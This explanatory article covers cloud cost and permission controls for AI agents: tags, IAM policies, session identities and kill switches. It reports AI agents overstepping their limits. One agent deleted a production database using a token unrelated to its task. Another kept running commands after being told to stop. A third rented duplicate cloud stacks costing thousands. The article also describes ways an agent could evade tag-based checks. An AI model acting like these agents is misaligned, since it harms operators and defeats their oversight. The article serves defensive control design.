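# Cloud Resource Tags and Kill Switches for Runaway AI Agents

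## Agents, cloud accounts and credentials

An AI agent is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over many steps. Companies use agents to write code, process data and look after computer systems, often with computing power rented from a cloud provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. An agent with access to a cloud account can rent machines by itself, and they cost money until someone releases them. Operators (the people or companies that run agents) therefore label what each agent creates with tags and prepare kill switches, which are ways to stop an agent from outside it. Both use cloud features that predate AI agents, and how well they work depends on how the provider identifies the sender of a request and what it keeps charging for.

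### The agent loop

An agent's model produces only text. In *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer guide for its Claude models, the operator lists the available tools and their input formats, and the model selects a tool by writing a structured request. A separate program, the orchestrator, reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next request or its final answer. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, calls this program the harness.

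The loop continues as long as the model's replies contain tool requests, a rule that doesn't limit the number of rounds. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Many operators therefore add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of iterations, a practice that Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes as common.

Each round also costs more as a loop gets longer. The model keeps no memory between requests, so Codex resends the whole conversation each time, and the total amount sent grows with the square of the number of rounds. If each round adds 1,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and price model use), Codex has sent about 5 million tokens after 100 rounds and about 20 million after 200. When the beginning of the conversation is unchanged, the provider can use caching to reuse earlier computation,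 and Bolin reports that the work of running the model then grows only in proportion to the conversation's length.

An agent's abilities depend on its tools, and the broadest tool in common use is the shell, which runs any command typed into it. The programmer Simon Willison points out that an agent with a shell can do anything its user could do by typing commands. If the user's machine holds cloud credentials, that includes renting more machines. Some tools run without going through the orchestrator. Anthropic runs web search and certain code execution on its own servers, and the operator's program usually gets no information about what ran until the finished response arrives.

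An agent can also start sub-agents, further model loops that each take on part of the task. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, every sub-agent has its own conversation and sends its own requests to the model. By default, Anthropic allows three layers of sub-agents below the main conversation and blocks the main agent from starting another while 20 are running, but it sets no limit on the total number started in a session (one continuous run of an agent on one task). OpenAI's *Subagents* page for Codex gives tighter defaults of six open threads and one layer, and warns that deeper nesting can turn a broad instruction into repeated rounds of new sub-agents. Sub-agents on the same machine usually have access to the same cloud credentials, so the cloud provider receives all their requests under one identity unless the operator arranges otherwise.

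### Accounts, resources and meters

Cloud customers order services through application programming interfaces (APIs). A program can request a machine, which is usually ready within minutes, and delete it with a similar request. A resource is anything a customer rents that has its own record with the provider, such as a virtual machine, a disk or a function (code that the provider runs on demand, on machines the customer doesn't manage).

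Resources sit inside a container, which AWS calls an account, Azure a subscription and Google Cloud a project. Larger customers have many of these and group them. Google Cloud's *About resource hierarchy* puts the organisation at the top, with folders, projects and resources below it, and access rules set on the organisation pass down to every resource. An agent given a role on the organisation can reach far more than the project it works in. Payment is set up separately, through billing accounts that pay for the projects linked to them, according to Google Cloud's *Guide to Cloud Billing Resource Organization and Access Management*. An operator who gives an agent its own project can read the agent's cloud costs from the project's total, but if several agents share a project, the total combines their costs.

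EC2 is AWS's service for renting virtual machines. *Amazon EC2 instance state changes* explains that AWS charges for each second a machine is in the running state, with a minimum of one minute, even if the machine sits idle and nobody connects to it. The command that creates the machine may finish in about two seconds, but the charges continue until another command stops the machine or it shuts itself down.

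An EC2 machine can be either stopped or terminated. A stopped machine has no usage charges and can start again later, but AWS keeps charging for its disks. Termination is permanent, but by default AWS deletes only the disk the machine started from and keeps any others. AWS's help page *Why was I charged for Amazon EC2* explains that leftover disks are charged by the capacity the customer reserved, regardless of use. An agent that tries to clean up after itself can leave disk charges running, because when a program shuts down an EC2 machine from the inside with the ordinary Linux shutdown command, a machine with a network disk stops by default instead of terminating.

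### Principals, roles and credentials

Every request to a cloud API is made under an identity called the principal, which may be a user, a role, or one session of a role. Unlike a user, a role has no permanent owner. A person, program or machine assumes the role temporarily and has its permissions only during that time.

AWS's *How IAM works* explains how the company's permission system, Identity and Access Management (IAM), decides whether to allow a request. IAM first checks the credential and matches it to a principal. It then checks the applicable policies against the action, the resource, the principal and circumstances such as the time, the sender's network address and any tags on the resource. IAM denies requests by default. It allows an action only if a policy allows it, any wider limits set by the organisation also allow it, and no policy explicitly denies it. The root user, the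 identity that opened the account, is mostly exempt from the default denial.

According to AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, AWS checks permissions when a principal makes a request. A running machine needs no new permission to keep running. If at noon an operator removes an agent's permission to create machines, the machines it created at eleven keep running.

A credential is a key, token or password that lets its holder act as a principal. On AWS, the long-lived kind is an access key, which consists of an identifier and a secret and does not expire. Anyone who copies both parts can use the key from anywhere until someone disables it, unless a policy restricts where it works. Temporary credentials expire after a few minutes to several hours, and AWS strongly recommends them over long-lived keys.

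Expiry limits the damage from stolen credentials. It does much less to stop a running agent, which can request new credentials before the old ones expire if it still has permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a report for the OpenID Foundation, notes that long tasks may outlive their first tokens and need a way to refresh them. A machine can also receive a role's credentials when it starts, and AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that these are available to every application on the machine. Those applications include the agent's shell and any program the agent leaves behind.

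### One agent and one request

For example, a company might run an agent called billing-07 to recalculate a year of customer invoices. The orchestrator runs on a small machine in the company's AWS account, and the agent holds three credentials, each from a different issuer. It gets temporary AWS credentials through a cloud role called data-job. Every request to the model includes a key from the model provider, which the provider uses to bill the company. A token for the company's code repository lets the agent fetch the invoicing program and save changes to it. Revoking (cancelling) one of these credentials leaves the other two working.

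To do the job, the agent creates four worker machines, an extra disk for each machine, a storage bucket for the results, and a scheduled function that looks for late invoices every 15 minutes. It gives the workers the data-job role as well, because they have to write to the bucket. The prices below are round figures assumed for the example.

| Resource | Meter | Assumed price | Cost over 30 days if nobody acts |
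|---|---|---|---|
| Four worker machines | Time in the running state | $0.40 an hour each | $1,152.00 |
| Four extra disks | Capacity reserved | $40 a month each | $160.00 |
| Scheduled function | Each run | $0.01 a run | $28.80 |
| Storage bucket | Data stored | $46 a month | $46.00 |

The recalculation takes three hours, and the four machines cost $4.80 for that time. If the agent leaves everything in place afterward, the month costs $1,386.80. Terminating the machines removes the largest item, but the disks, the function and the bucket still cost $234.80 a month. These figures exclude the model calls, which a different company bills.

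The request that created the worker machines took the following path.

1. The model writes a tool request that names the shell and gives a command, `aws ec2 run-instances --count 4`, with the machine type, the disks and the role.
2. The orchestrator reads the request and runs the command on its own machine.
3. The AWS command-line program finds the data-job credentials there, signs a message with them and sends it to the EC2 interface.
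4. IAM matches the credentials to a session of the data-job role, checks the policies and allows the action.
5. EC2 creates four records and returns four identifiers. The orchestrator passes them to the model as text, and the command is over.
6. The machines reach the running state and four meters start.
7. AWS adds up the running time, in this case 12 machine-hours if someone ends the rental on schedule, multiplies it by the price and puts $4.80 on the account's bill under EC2.

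The message that reaches AWS in the third step carries a role and a network address, but not the invoice task, the employee who set it or the model's reasons. An employee who had assumed the data-job role on that machine would send much the same message. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace many of agents' security problems to the fact that the user who requested the task, the model that chose the action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request may all be distinct. (They use "orchestrator" for the planning model; here it means the program that executes the model's requests.) Unless somebody has attached a tag such as `agent-id = billing-07`, the bill shows even less, only the sum charged for a type of machine in an account.

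### Seeing, limiting and stopping

Operators often speak of having an agent "under control" when they have done only one of three separate things.

To see what billing-07 does, an operator needs records such as the orchestrator's log of tool calls, the provider's log of requests and a cost report. A report that four machines are running does not stop or change them. It may also arrive late, because usage has to be metered before it can be totaled.

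Limiting the agent means deciding beforehand what it can do. The operator might write a policy that denies data-job any large machine, or set the orchestrator to stop after 50 rounds. The agent can still waste money within those limits, and a policy written after the fact applies only to later requests. The distinction between limiting and stopping the agent is slightly less clear when reaching a limit ends the loop, as the cap on rounds does, but that cap counts the agent's steps and isn't connected to the meters on the machines.

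The effect of stopping the agent depends on what the operator shuts down. Killing the orchestrator ends the loop, because no program is left to send requests to the model or run the model's commands. The four workers keep running, still holding credentials for the data-job role, and the function still runs every 15 minutes. If the operator kills only the orchestrator at 6 p.m. on Friday, the worker machines will cost another $96 by 6 a.m. on Monday.

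## What counts as a runaway agent

Strictly, a runaway agent is one whose spending or actions go beyond what its operator authorised and continue until something outside the agent stops them. People also use the phrase more loosely for loops, large bills, deleted files and stolen keys, which call for different responses. The employee who finds those four machines on Monday may well report a runaway agent, although the agent stopped on Friday.

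### Authorisation and continuation

An operator's authorisation is narrower than the permissions a cloud provider checks. When IAM allows billing-07 to create a machine, it has only checked that the data-job role's policies cover the request. The operator authorised the agent to recalculate invoices, within any limits they stated and with whatever the task plainly needs. Even if the role's permissions cover 500 machines, the agent is not authorised to rent 500 for a job that needs four. When operators state no limit, as many do, somebody has to judge afterwards what they would have accepted.

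The excess must also continue until something outside the agent stops it, such as an employee who kills the orchestrator, a cloud provider that refuses further requests or a bank that declines the card. An agent that goes over its budget, finishes the job and deletes its machines has overrun, which may be expensive but leaves nothing to shut down. An agent that ends when it reaches the orchestrator's cap of 50 rounds has not run away, at least in terms of rounds, because the cap is one of the operator's own limits.

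Suppose the operator of billing-07 authorised four machines at a time and $20 of machine time. Here is how the definition applies to some possible outcomes at the earlier price of $0.40 an hour per machine.

| What happens | Machine cost | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs 12 hours instead of three, then terminates its four machines | $19.20 | Authorised use |
| The agent rents 20 machines for five hours, then terminates them | $40.00 | Overrun |
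| The agent finishes in three hours but leaves its four machines running, and an employee terminates them 30 days after they started | $1,152.00 | Runaway spending |
| The agent terminates its machines after three hours, then emails every customer the same invoice every ten minutes until an employee kills the orchestrator | $4.80 | Runaway activity |
| The operator approves 200 machines and $2,000 for a rerun, and the agent uses 200 machines for 20 hours | $1,600.00 | Authorised heavy use |
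| A thief copies the data-job credentials and rents 200 machines for 20 hours | $1,600.00 | Credential theft |

The repeated emails would never set off a budget alert, because the machines cost what the operator expected. To discover the problem, somebody has to read the agent's action log or a customer has to complain. The leftover machines are harder to classify, since the agent's loop has ended. They count as runaway spending because the charges the agent started continue beyond what the operator authorised.

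Some very large bills are deliberate. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, reports that the programmer Scott Chacon spent $15,000 and used 45 billion tokens to rewrite the version-control program Git in another programming language. By that account, Chacon set a hard budget, read the bill and decided that the result was worth the money. He spent more than twice the $6,531 in the post's title, which was a bill the operator did not want.

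### The DN42 incident

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise with the routing technology of the internet's backbone. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a participant's account of an incident there, with chat logs. On 9 May 2026, an account named JertLinc3522 opened a request on DN42's code-hosting site. The poster claimed to be an AI agent whose user wanted it to join and index the network. Its instructions prevented it from writing code in repositories, so it asked an administrator to register it. It also mentioned a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire.

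The volunteers closed the request and sent the agent to the registration guide. When it replied that it needed its user's explicit permission to write code, they told it to ask. According to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network*, the user agreed, and later that day the agent submitted its own registration, with a plan to scan DN42's address range every hour. The agent followed its operator's check on writing code, but no similar check seems to have covered renting machines.

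The agent chose five AWS m8g.12xlarge machines for the scan, each with 48 virtual processors and 22.5 gigabits per second of network capacity, according to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*. It also added load balancers, which spread traffic over several machines, and AWS Lambda functions. Scanning is common on DN42. Lan Tian explains that many participants don't object to it, but that people who scan usually announce it on the mailing list, let others opt out and keep to a reasonable rate. The agent proposed to send about 100 gigabits per second at the network, where many participants had connections of between 100 megabits and 1 gigabit per second.

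No amount of capacity would have completed the scan. The range contains 2^120 addresses, or 2^56 blocks of 2^64 addresses, the usual size of a single local network. If each probe takes up 80 bytes, a 100-gigabit connection can send about 156 million probes a second and would take about 3,700 years to scan one block. A DN42 member in the chat roughly estimated a thousand years per block. InfoQ reports community estimates that the workload would have fitted on a server costing $5 a month, presumably because a useful index needs only the addresses in use.

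The agent rented the machines without waiting for the volunteers to accept its registration. It then urged them several times to hurry because the machines were standing by and costing money. Some volunteers argued with the plan on technical grounds. Others tried to waste the agent's tokens and its operator's AWS money. They had it calculate scanning times, asked for an elaborate opt-out procedure, got it to build a website that listed participants' "happiness level", and directed it to a page of machine-generated nonsense, which it recognised as such. None of these people had access to the AWS account, but they could add to the bill because the agent acted on messages from strangers.

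The operator later gave a more ordinary explanation for the bill, that the agent had repeatedly applied the same CloudFormation template. CloudFormation is an AWS service that creates a set of resources, called a stack, from one template file. Each time the agent applied the template, AWS created another copy of the machines, load balancers and functions. The total cost of such repetition grows much faster than the running time, because AWS keeps charging for every earlier copy as it adds new ones. If billing-07 created four new machines every ten minutes and deleted none, it would have spent about $701 after 12 hours and $2,784 after 24, unless it reached the account's machine quota first.

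The DN42 bill came to $6,531.30 after about a day, an average of $272 an hour. If each large machine cost $2.50 an hour (an assumed round figure), the five in the plan would have cost $300 for the day, less than a twentieth of the total. The rest would have to come from duplicates, load balancers, functions and traffic.

A series of credit card charges alerted the operator. They shut the agent down about 24 hours after it had first appeared and wrote on the registration request that the cost was too high. About an hour later, someone claiming to be the operator emailed the DN42 mailing list with the amount of the bill and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. According to the operator, AWS later reduced the charge by 71%, to $1,894.

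Most of this is hard to check. Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, points out that the story depends on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, since the original request is behind a sign-in and the email is missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's text also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place. One volunteer suspected a scam on the first day because of the odd talk of deadlines. Kelly adds that nobody outside knows whether the operator had set any alerts, so the incident is evidence of a missing control rather than a failed one.

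If the account is accurate, the agent kept going until somebody stopped it, but it is less clear whether it exceeded its authorisation. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* claims that the agent did exactly what its instructions asked, in the most expensive way available, and InfoQ reports that the operator had given it full access to AWS. On that view, the operator authorised an open-ended task with open-ended means and then regretted the price. That fairly describes the first five machines but not the duplicates, because the task didn't call for a second copy of the stack and the operator rejected the cost on seeing it. The first run needed written limits like the restricted AWS key and the scanning limit of 100 megabits per second that the operator promised for a second attempt.

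### Stolen keys and an unexplained bill

A person with a stolen key can run up a similar bill without an agent. InfoQ compares the DN42 case with that of a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 in a single day. Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who made the case public, reported that attackers had extracted long-lived access keys from one of the agency's EC2 machines. They used the keys to run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for calling AI models from several companies.

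The agency had tried out a chatbot on Bedrock and reused existing keys that had full access to the service. It meant to use Haiku, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, and expected to pay less than $100. But in 2025 AWS had removed the setting that let customers turn on models individually, so the thieves could call all of them.

In both cases, AWS received valid requests from a principal with the necessary permissions, and the owner learned of the spending late because billing data can lag by up to a day. The remedies differ. Switching off the agency's chatbot would not have reduced the charges, because the thieves had their own copy of the keys, so the agency needed to disable the keys. An operator who sees only a jump in cost can compare the provider's request log with the orchestrator's tool-call log. Requests that match no tool call came from somewhere else, such as a thief or a program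 the agent left running.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* calls this kind of theft LLMjacking and credits the security company Sysdig with identifying it in May 2024. The attacker confirms that a stolen key can call models, checks whether the victim logs model calls, and starts using the models if there is no log. Some attackers resell the access through chatbot services without content filters. Sysdig observed costs approaching $100,000 a day on victims' accounts.

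Igor Zhdanko, a solutions architect quoted by InfoQ, says a stolen key for a model service can run up thousands of dollars almost immediately, while thieves who want to profit from ordinary cloud resources need infrastructure they can turn into money. Customers of other providers have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes an attacker who found a forgotten public key and used it to send 60,000 requests.

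It isn't always possible to tell whether a runaway agent caused a bill. In May 2026 The Register reported that an AWS customer had received a bill of roughly $30,000 for using Claude on Bedrock. AI Productivity's *AWS User Hits $30,000 Bedrock Bill as Cost Anomaly Detection Fails*, a short summary of that report, explains how a looping agent could cause such a bill but offers no evidence that one did. An ordinary program that processed far more data than planned would produce the same charges. Until somebody establishes the cause, this case shouldn't count as a runaway agent.

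AWS's Cost Anomaly Detection, which looks for unusual spending, did not warn the customer. AI Productivity suggested badly set thresholds, slow detection or a blind spot. A blind spot is the most likely of these, because AWS stated in its documentation that the service did not monitor Claude models on Bedrock, which appear on the bill as charges from Anthropic. AWS (2026) extended the monitoring to these models on 19 August, about three months after The Register's report.

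### A deletion in nine seconds

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account about 30 hours later, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. To fix the problem, it deleted a volume (a disk) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

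To do that, the agent needed a token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway didn't restrict tokens by purpose, so this one could also delete disks. The agent sent a single request, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the volume with the production data was deleted in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest backup elsewhere was three months old.

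The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Early reports described a lasting loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reported months of lost consumer data, and OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public incident database, also listed significant data loss. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway later wrote that the company had recovered the database and the customer had all its data back.

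The agent caused a lot of harm but spent almost nothing, since it rented nothing and sent one request. The action was also unauthorised, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything and its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. But the action didn't continue. The agent had finished and could answer by the time Crane questioned it. Under the definition, this was an unauthorised action and not a runaway, even though it did more damage than many runaways do.

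A kill switch would have been useless here, because an employee would have had to notice the request, understand it and act on it within nine seconds. PocketOS needed either a safeguard that would have blocked the deletion, such as a token restricted to web domains, or a way to reverse it. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers can now reverse deletions through Railway's programming interface for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

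Crane quotes a long confession in which the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. The confession has limited value as evidence because a model writes such an explanation afterwards, in reply to a question, and it may not match what produced the action. The request itself and the token's permissions are more reliable evidence.

Crane also mentions an earlier incident that comes closer to runaway activity. In December 2025 a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly admitted a serious bug in the feature that should have restrained the agent. Crane had a motive to list his supplier's failures, but the example helps define a runaway agent. A typed order to stop reaches the model as more text, and it works only if the model complies in its next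 reply. To stop an agent from outside, the operator has to act on something the model doesn't control, such as the orchestrator's process or the agent's credentials.

### How often sessions exceed expectations

The survey figures on runaway agents use a looser definition. In a survey published on 24 November by Cognizant (2026), an IT services company, 97% of organisations reported that at least one agent session had exceeded its expected cost or activity. In 36% of them, a session had materially affected the budget or operations. Loop breakers, which automatically stop an agent that keeps repeating itself, were the least common safeguard in the survey, at 32%. Only 46% of organisations had defined, for most of their workflows, when a person steps in.

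Cognizant surveyed 250 people responsible for cloud and technology costs in the United States, the United Kingdom and India between 27 August and 5 September 2026. All were directors or more senior at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and all had a good view of their company's AI spending. The survey provides little evidence about small companies or individual operators like the one on DN42. Cognizant benefits if readers find the figures alarming, because it sells AI Nexus, a product for making AI costs predictable, and promotes it at the end of the article.

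Cognizant's interests aside, the 97% is less dramatic than it looks because it counts organisations that have ever had an unexpectedly expensive session, and large companies run many sessions. If one session in 1,000 cost more than expected, independently of the others, a company with 3,500 sessions would have a 97% chance of at least one. An unexpectedly expensive session may also have ended by itself, which would make it an overrun rather than a runaway. The 36% is more informative because it requires real consequences, but it also includes sessions that nobody had to stop.

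Cognizant also found that 72% of organisations had gone over budget on AI projects, though it acknowledges that this doesn't prove runaway sessions were the cause. The shortage of loop breakers is a more specific finding. A breaker that detected repeated use of the same CloudFormation template could have stopped the duplication on DN42 after a few copies. It would not have caught the agent at PocketOS, which sent its request only once.

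## Tagging resources and sessions by agent

A tag is a key and a value attached to a resource or an identity, such as `agent-id = billing-07`. An operator who finds 20 unfamiliar machines in a cloud account can use tags to see which of them were created by agents, which agent created each one, and whom to ask about them.

AgentCore, AWS's service for running agents, stores tags as text without attaching any meaning to them, and it doesn't assign them automatically, according to the *Tagging AgentCore resources* page of its guide. Customers can edit or remove tags at any time, and deleting a resource deletes its tags too. Each resource can have up to 50 tags, with keys of up to 128 characters and values of up to 256.

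A tag doesn't limit or stop anything unless a policy or program reads it. If the agent on DN42 had tagged every duplicate machine correctly, the duplicates would have been easier to find, but the bill would still have been $6,531.

### Four places to record an agent's identity

On AWS, an operator can record an agent's identity on the resource, the role, or a single session of the role, or in the source identity, a value that AWS stores when a program assumes a role. The last column of the table covers role chaining, in which a program uses one role's credentials to assume another.

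| Where | Who sets it | Can it change later? | After role chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on the resource | Whoever creates the resource, or anyone else with permission to tag it | Yes | Stays on the resource |
| Tag on the role | An administrator, or anyone else with permission to tag roles | Yes | Does not carry over; the next role's own tags apply |
| Session tag | The program that assumes the role, or the company's sign-in system | Not during the session, but the next session can have different tags | Carries over only if the caller marked it as transitive |
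| Source identity | The program that assumes the role, or the company's sign-in system | No | Always carries over |

A tag on a resource describes the resource, not the sender of a request. If an employee logs in to one of billing-07's machines and uses it for something else, the machine still has the tag `agent-id = billing-07`. A tag on a role applies to everyone who uses the role, so it can't distinguish between agents that share the data-job role.

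Session tags can distinguish them, because each agent gets its own session. According to AWS, a session tag overrides a tag with the same key on the role, and a transitive tag also overrides the matching tag on the next role in a chain. Suppose billing-07 uses its data-job session to assume a second role tagged `agent-id = shared`. If the first session's `agent-id` tag is transitive, the second session keeps the value `billing-07`. Otherwise the second session gets the value `shared`, and the tag no longer identifies the agent.

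The source identity is harder to lose. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* states that nobody can change the value once a session has it, and that AWS refuses attempts to set a different one later in the chain. It's a single value of 2 to 64 characters, which is enough for the agent's name but not for a set of tags. CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, records it with the actions taken during the session, and a policy can use it to block one agent's requests. The role session name, another label that the caller chooses, is less dependable because it can change during role chaining, as AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns.

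AWS doesn't check that a source identity or session tag is true. The program that assumes the role chooses both, so the agent must not be able to access that program. The company could run a small launcher on a separate machine. At the start of each task, the launcher would assume data-job and give the orchestrator only the resulting temporary credentials. If the launcher ran on the agent's machine, the agent could use its shell to find the launcher's own credentials and open a session as billing-08.

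AWS operates several servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools, and it adds two markers to each request that passes through them. One shows that the request came through such a server, and the other names the server. In its guidance on agents, AWS says that callers can't forge these markers, whereas an operator who runs their own MCP server has to trust that nobody has modified its code. The markers don't identify the agent, though, and they are missing when an agent bypasses the server and calls AWS from its shell.

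### One account per agent

An operator can also give each agent its own AWS account. Everything in the account then belongs to the agent, including untagged resources. A principal in one account can't act on resources in another unless somebody grants it access. Each account has its own machine quotas, so a runaway agent can't use up the capacity another agent needs. The organisation can cap the permissions of everyone in an account with a service control policy, a rule it sets above its accounts.

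Tags on a shared account don't by themselves stop one agent from acting on another's resources. If the shared account data-job allows the agent billing-07 to terminate any machine, billing-07 can terminate one tagged `agent-id = billing-08`. A policy can deny requests when the session's tag doesn't match the resource's, but the operator has to write that policy for every service the agent can use.

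Connecting the accounts leaves gaps in the boundary. When billing-07 assumes a role in the company's main account, any machine it creates with that role belongs to the main account. Each new account also needs network connections, logging and access to the data the agent works on. That effort is reasonable for an agent that recalculates invoices every month, but less so for hundreds of one-off tasks. Since an account holds the work of all its agent's sessions, the operator still needs tags to tell Friday's run from Thursday's.

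### A tag scheme for billing-07

Suppose billing-07 starts its three-hour recalculation at 3 p.m. UTC on Friday 2 October 2026. Five tags are enough to identify what it creates.

| Key | Value | What it tells an employee |
|---|---|---|
| `agent-id` | `billing-07` | Which agent created the resource |
| `session-id` | `billing-07-20261002-1500` | Which run of the agent created it |
| `owner` | `finance-systems@example.com` | Whom to ask before deleting it |
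| `purpose` | `invoice-recalculation` | What it was for |
| `expires-at` | `2026-10-02T20:00Z` | When nobody should need it any more |

The launcher sets all five as session tags, and the agent copies them to each resource it creates. The owner should be a team, not an individual, because an employee may leave the company while the resource still exists. The purpose shouldn't name a customer, since anyone with permission to list the resources may be able to read it.

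The expiry time includes two spare hours in case the job runs late. It suits the worker machines but not the storage bucket, which holds the results the company wanted. The bucket needs a later expiry or a value such as `keep`. An expiry tag doesn't shut anything down by itself, so machines the agent leaves running on Friday will still be running on Monday.

An EC2 machine can have both an `agent-id` and an `Agent-ID` tag with different values. AWS explains that policy conditions ignore case in tag keys, so a rule about one tag can match the other. Tag values are case-sensitive, so a search for `billing-07` misses `Billing-07`. AWS recommends the `aws:TagKeys` condition, which restricts the keys that a request may use.

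### Refusing resources with the wrong tag

An agent may forget to copy the tags or misspell them, so the operator can have AWS refuse to create a resource unless its tag matches the tag on the session that requests it. AWS's *Using tags in IAM permission policies* gives an example that permits a request only if these two values match. The following rule instead denies mismatched requests, because a denial still applies if another policy gives the agent broad permission to create machines.

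```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
  "Resource": [
    "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*",
    "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"
  ],
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {
      "aws:RequestTag/agent-id": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id}"
    }
  }
}
```

`ec2:RunInstances` creates machines. `aws:RequestTag/agent-id` is the tag in the agent's request, and `aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id` is the tag on its session. The two resource lines limit the rule to machines and disks because a request for a machine also refers to existing resources that it doesn't tag, such as a network and a disk image. A rule that covered those would refuse every request.

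With this rule in place, the request for the four workers takes the following path.

1. The launcher assumes data-job with the five session tags and the source identity `billing-07`. The role's trust policy, which determines who may assume it, refuses the launcher if a required tag is missing.
2. AWS returns temporary credentials, and the launcher gives them to the orchestrator.
3. The agent writes its `run-instances` command and lists the tags twice, once for the machines and once for their disks.
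4. IAM compares the `agent-id` in the request with the one on the session.
5. If the request has no such tag or a different value, IAM refuses it and EC2 creates nothing. The orchestrator passes the error to the model, which can correct the command and try again.
6. If the values match, the denial doesn't apply, and IAM checks whether data-job has permission to create machines.
7. Because the request contains tags, IAM also checks whether data-job may attach them, which is a separate permission called `ec2:CreateTags`.
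8. EC2 creates the machines and disks with their tags already on them.

Putting the condition only on `ec2:CreateTags` would let an agent launch untagged machines. AWS's *Grant permission to tag Amazon EC2 resources during creation* explains that IAM doesn't check that permission when a request contains no tags.

A session without an `agent-id` tag needs a separate rule because IAM has no tag value to compare with the request. The operator can add a second deny statement with a `Null` condition on `aws:PrincipalTag/agent-id`, which applies when the tag is missing. This statement should cover only the agents' roles, or it will also block employees whose sessions lack the tag.

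Each required tag needs a separate denial. Adding `session-id` to the `agent-id` condition would weaken the rule because, as AWS points out, IAM combines the conditions in a statement with AND. The denial would apply only if both tags were wrong, so an agent with the right `agent-id` could write any `session-id`.

Even when it works, this policy checks only tags, so Billing-07 could create 500 correctly tagged machines if its role and the account's quota allowed it.

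### Protecting tags from later edits

On EC2, the `ec2:CreateTags` permission allows overwriting tags as well as adding them. An agent with unrestricted use of this permission could create a machine tagged `billing-07` and change the tag to `billing-08` a minute later.

AWS provides a condition called `ec2:CreateAction` for this. If the operator allows `ec2:CreateTags` only when `ec2:CreateAction` is `RunInstances`, the agent can attach tags only while it creates a machine. The operator should also withhold `ec2:DeleteTags`. The agent then can't change any of the five tags, including the expiry time. If the job runs late, the launcher or an employee has to extend the expiry time.

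Some agents need to edit tags, for instance to mark which machines have finished. AWS's *Securing resource tags used for authorization using a service control policy* describes a more flexible set of denials. Adapted to `agent-id`, they refuse a change in any of these cases:

- The resource already has an `agent-id` that differs from the one on the session.
- The request would set `agent-id` to a value other than the session's.
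- The session has no `agent-id` at all.

An administrator's role is exempt so that somebody can correct mistakes. Under these rules, billing-07 can't change billing-08's tags or relabel a machine as billing-08's, but it can still change `expires-at` on its own machines. If a cleanup program relies on that tag, the operator has to protect it separately.

These rules also get long because AWS services use different names for the same operation. Tagging is `ec2:CreateTags` for machines, `rds:AddTagsToResource` for databases and `elasticloadbalancing:AddTags` for load balancers, which the DN42 agent also used. The example policy in the AWS post covers four services and uses 2,859 of the 5,120 bytes that AWS allowed at the time. The author estimated that 4 to 18 more services would fit.

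Role tags need the same protection. An agent with the `iam:TagRole` permission could change the tag on its own role, and that tag applies to the session unless the session has its own tag with the same key.

### Azure and Google Cloud

Microsoft Azure also has tags, and its Azure Policy service can reject a new resource that lacks a required one. Azure Policy doesn't consider who requested the resource, so an operator can't use it to compare a resource's tag with a tag on the requesting session, as in AWS. The nearest equivalent is to give each agent its own resource group, which is a container for related resources, and its own managed identity, which is Azure's counterpart to an AWS role for programs.

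Azure resources don't inherit their resource group's tags by default. A built-in policy can copy a tag from the group to each resource when somebody creates or updates it, replacing any other value. This works only if the agent can't edit the group's tags. Azure's Contributor role, a common choice for automated work, allows those edits, so the agent needs a narrower role.

Google Cloud has separate labels and tags, whose functions AWS combines. Labels are free text on a resource, used for searching and cost reports, and anyone who can update the resource can usually change them. For tags, an administrator defines the permitted keys and values in advance, and a principal needs permission to attach each one. Resources inherit tags from the project, folder or organisation above them, and access rules can refer to tags but not to labels. An operator can therefore put one tag on an agent's project,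 where it applies to everything that supports tags, and withhold permission to change it.

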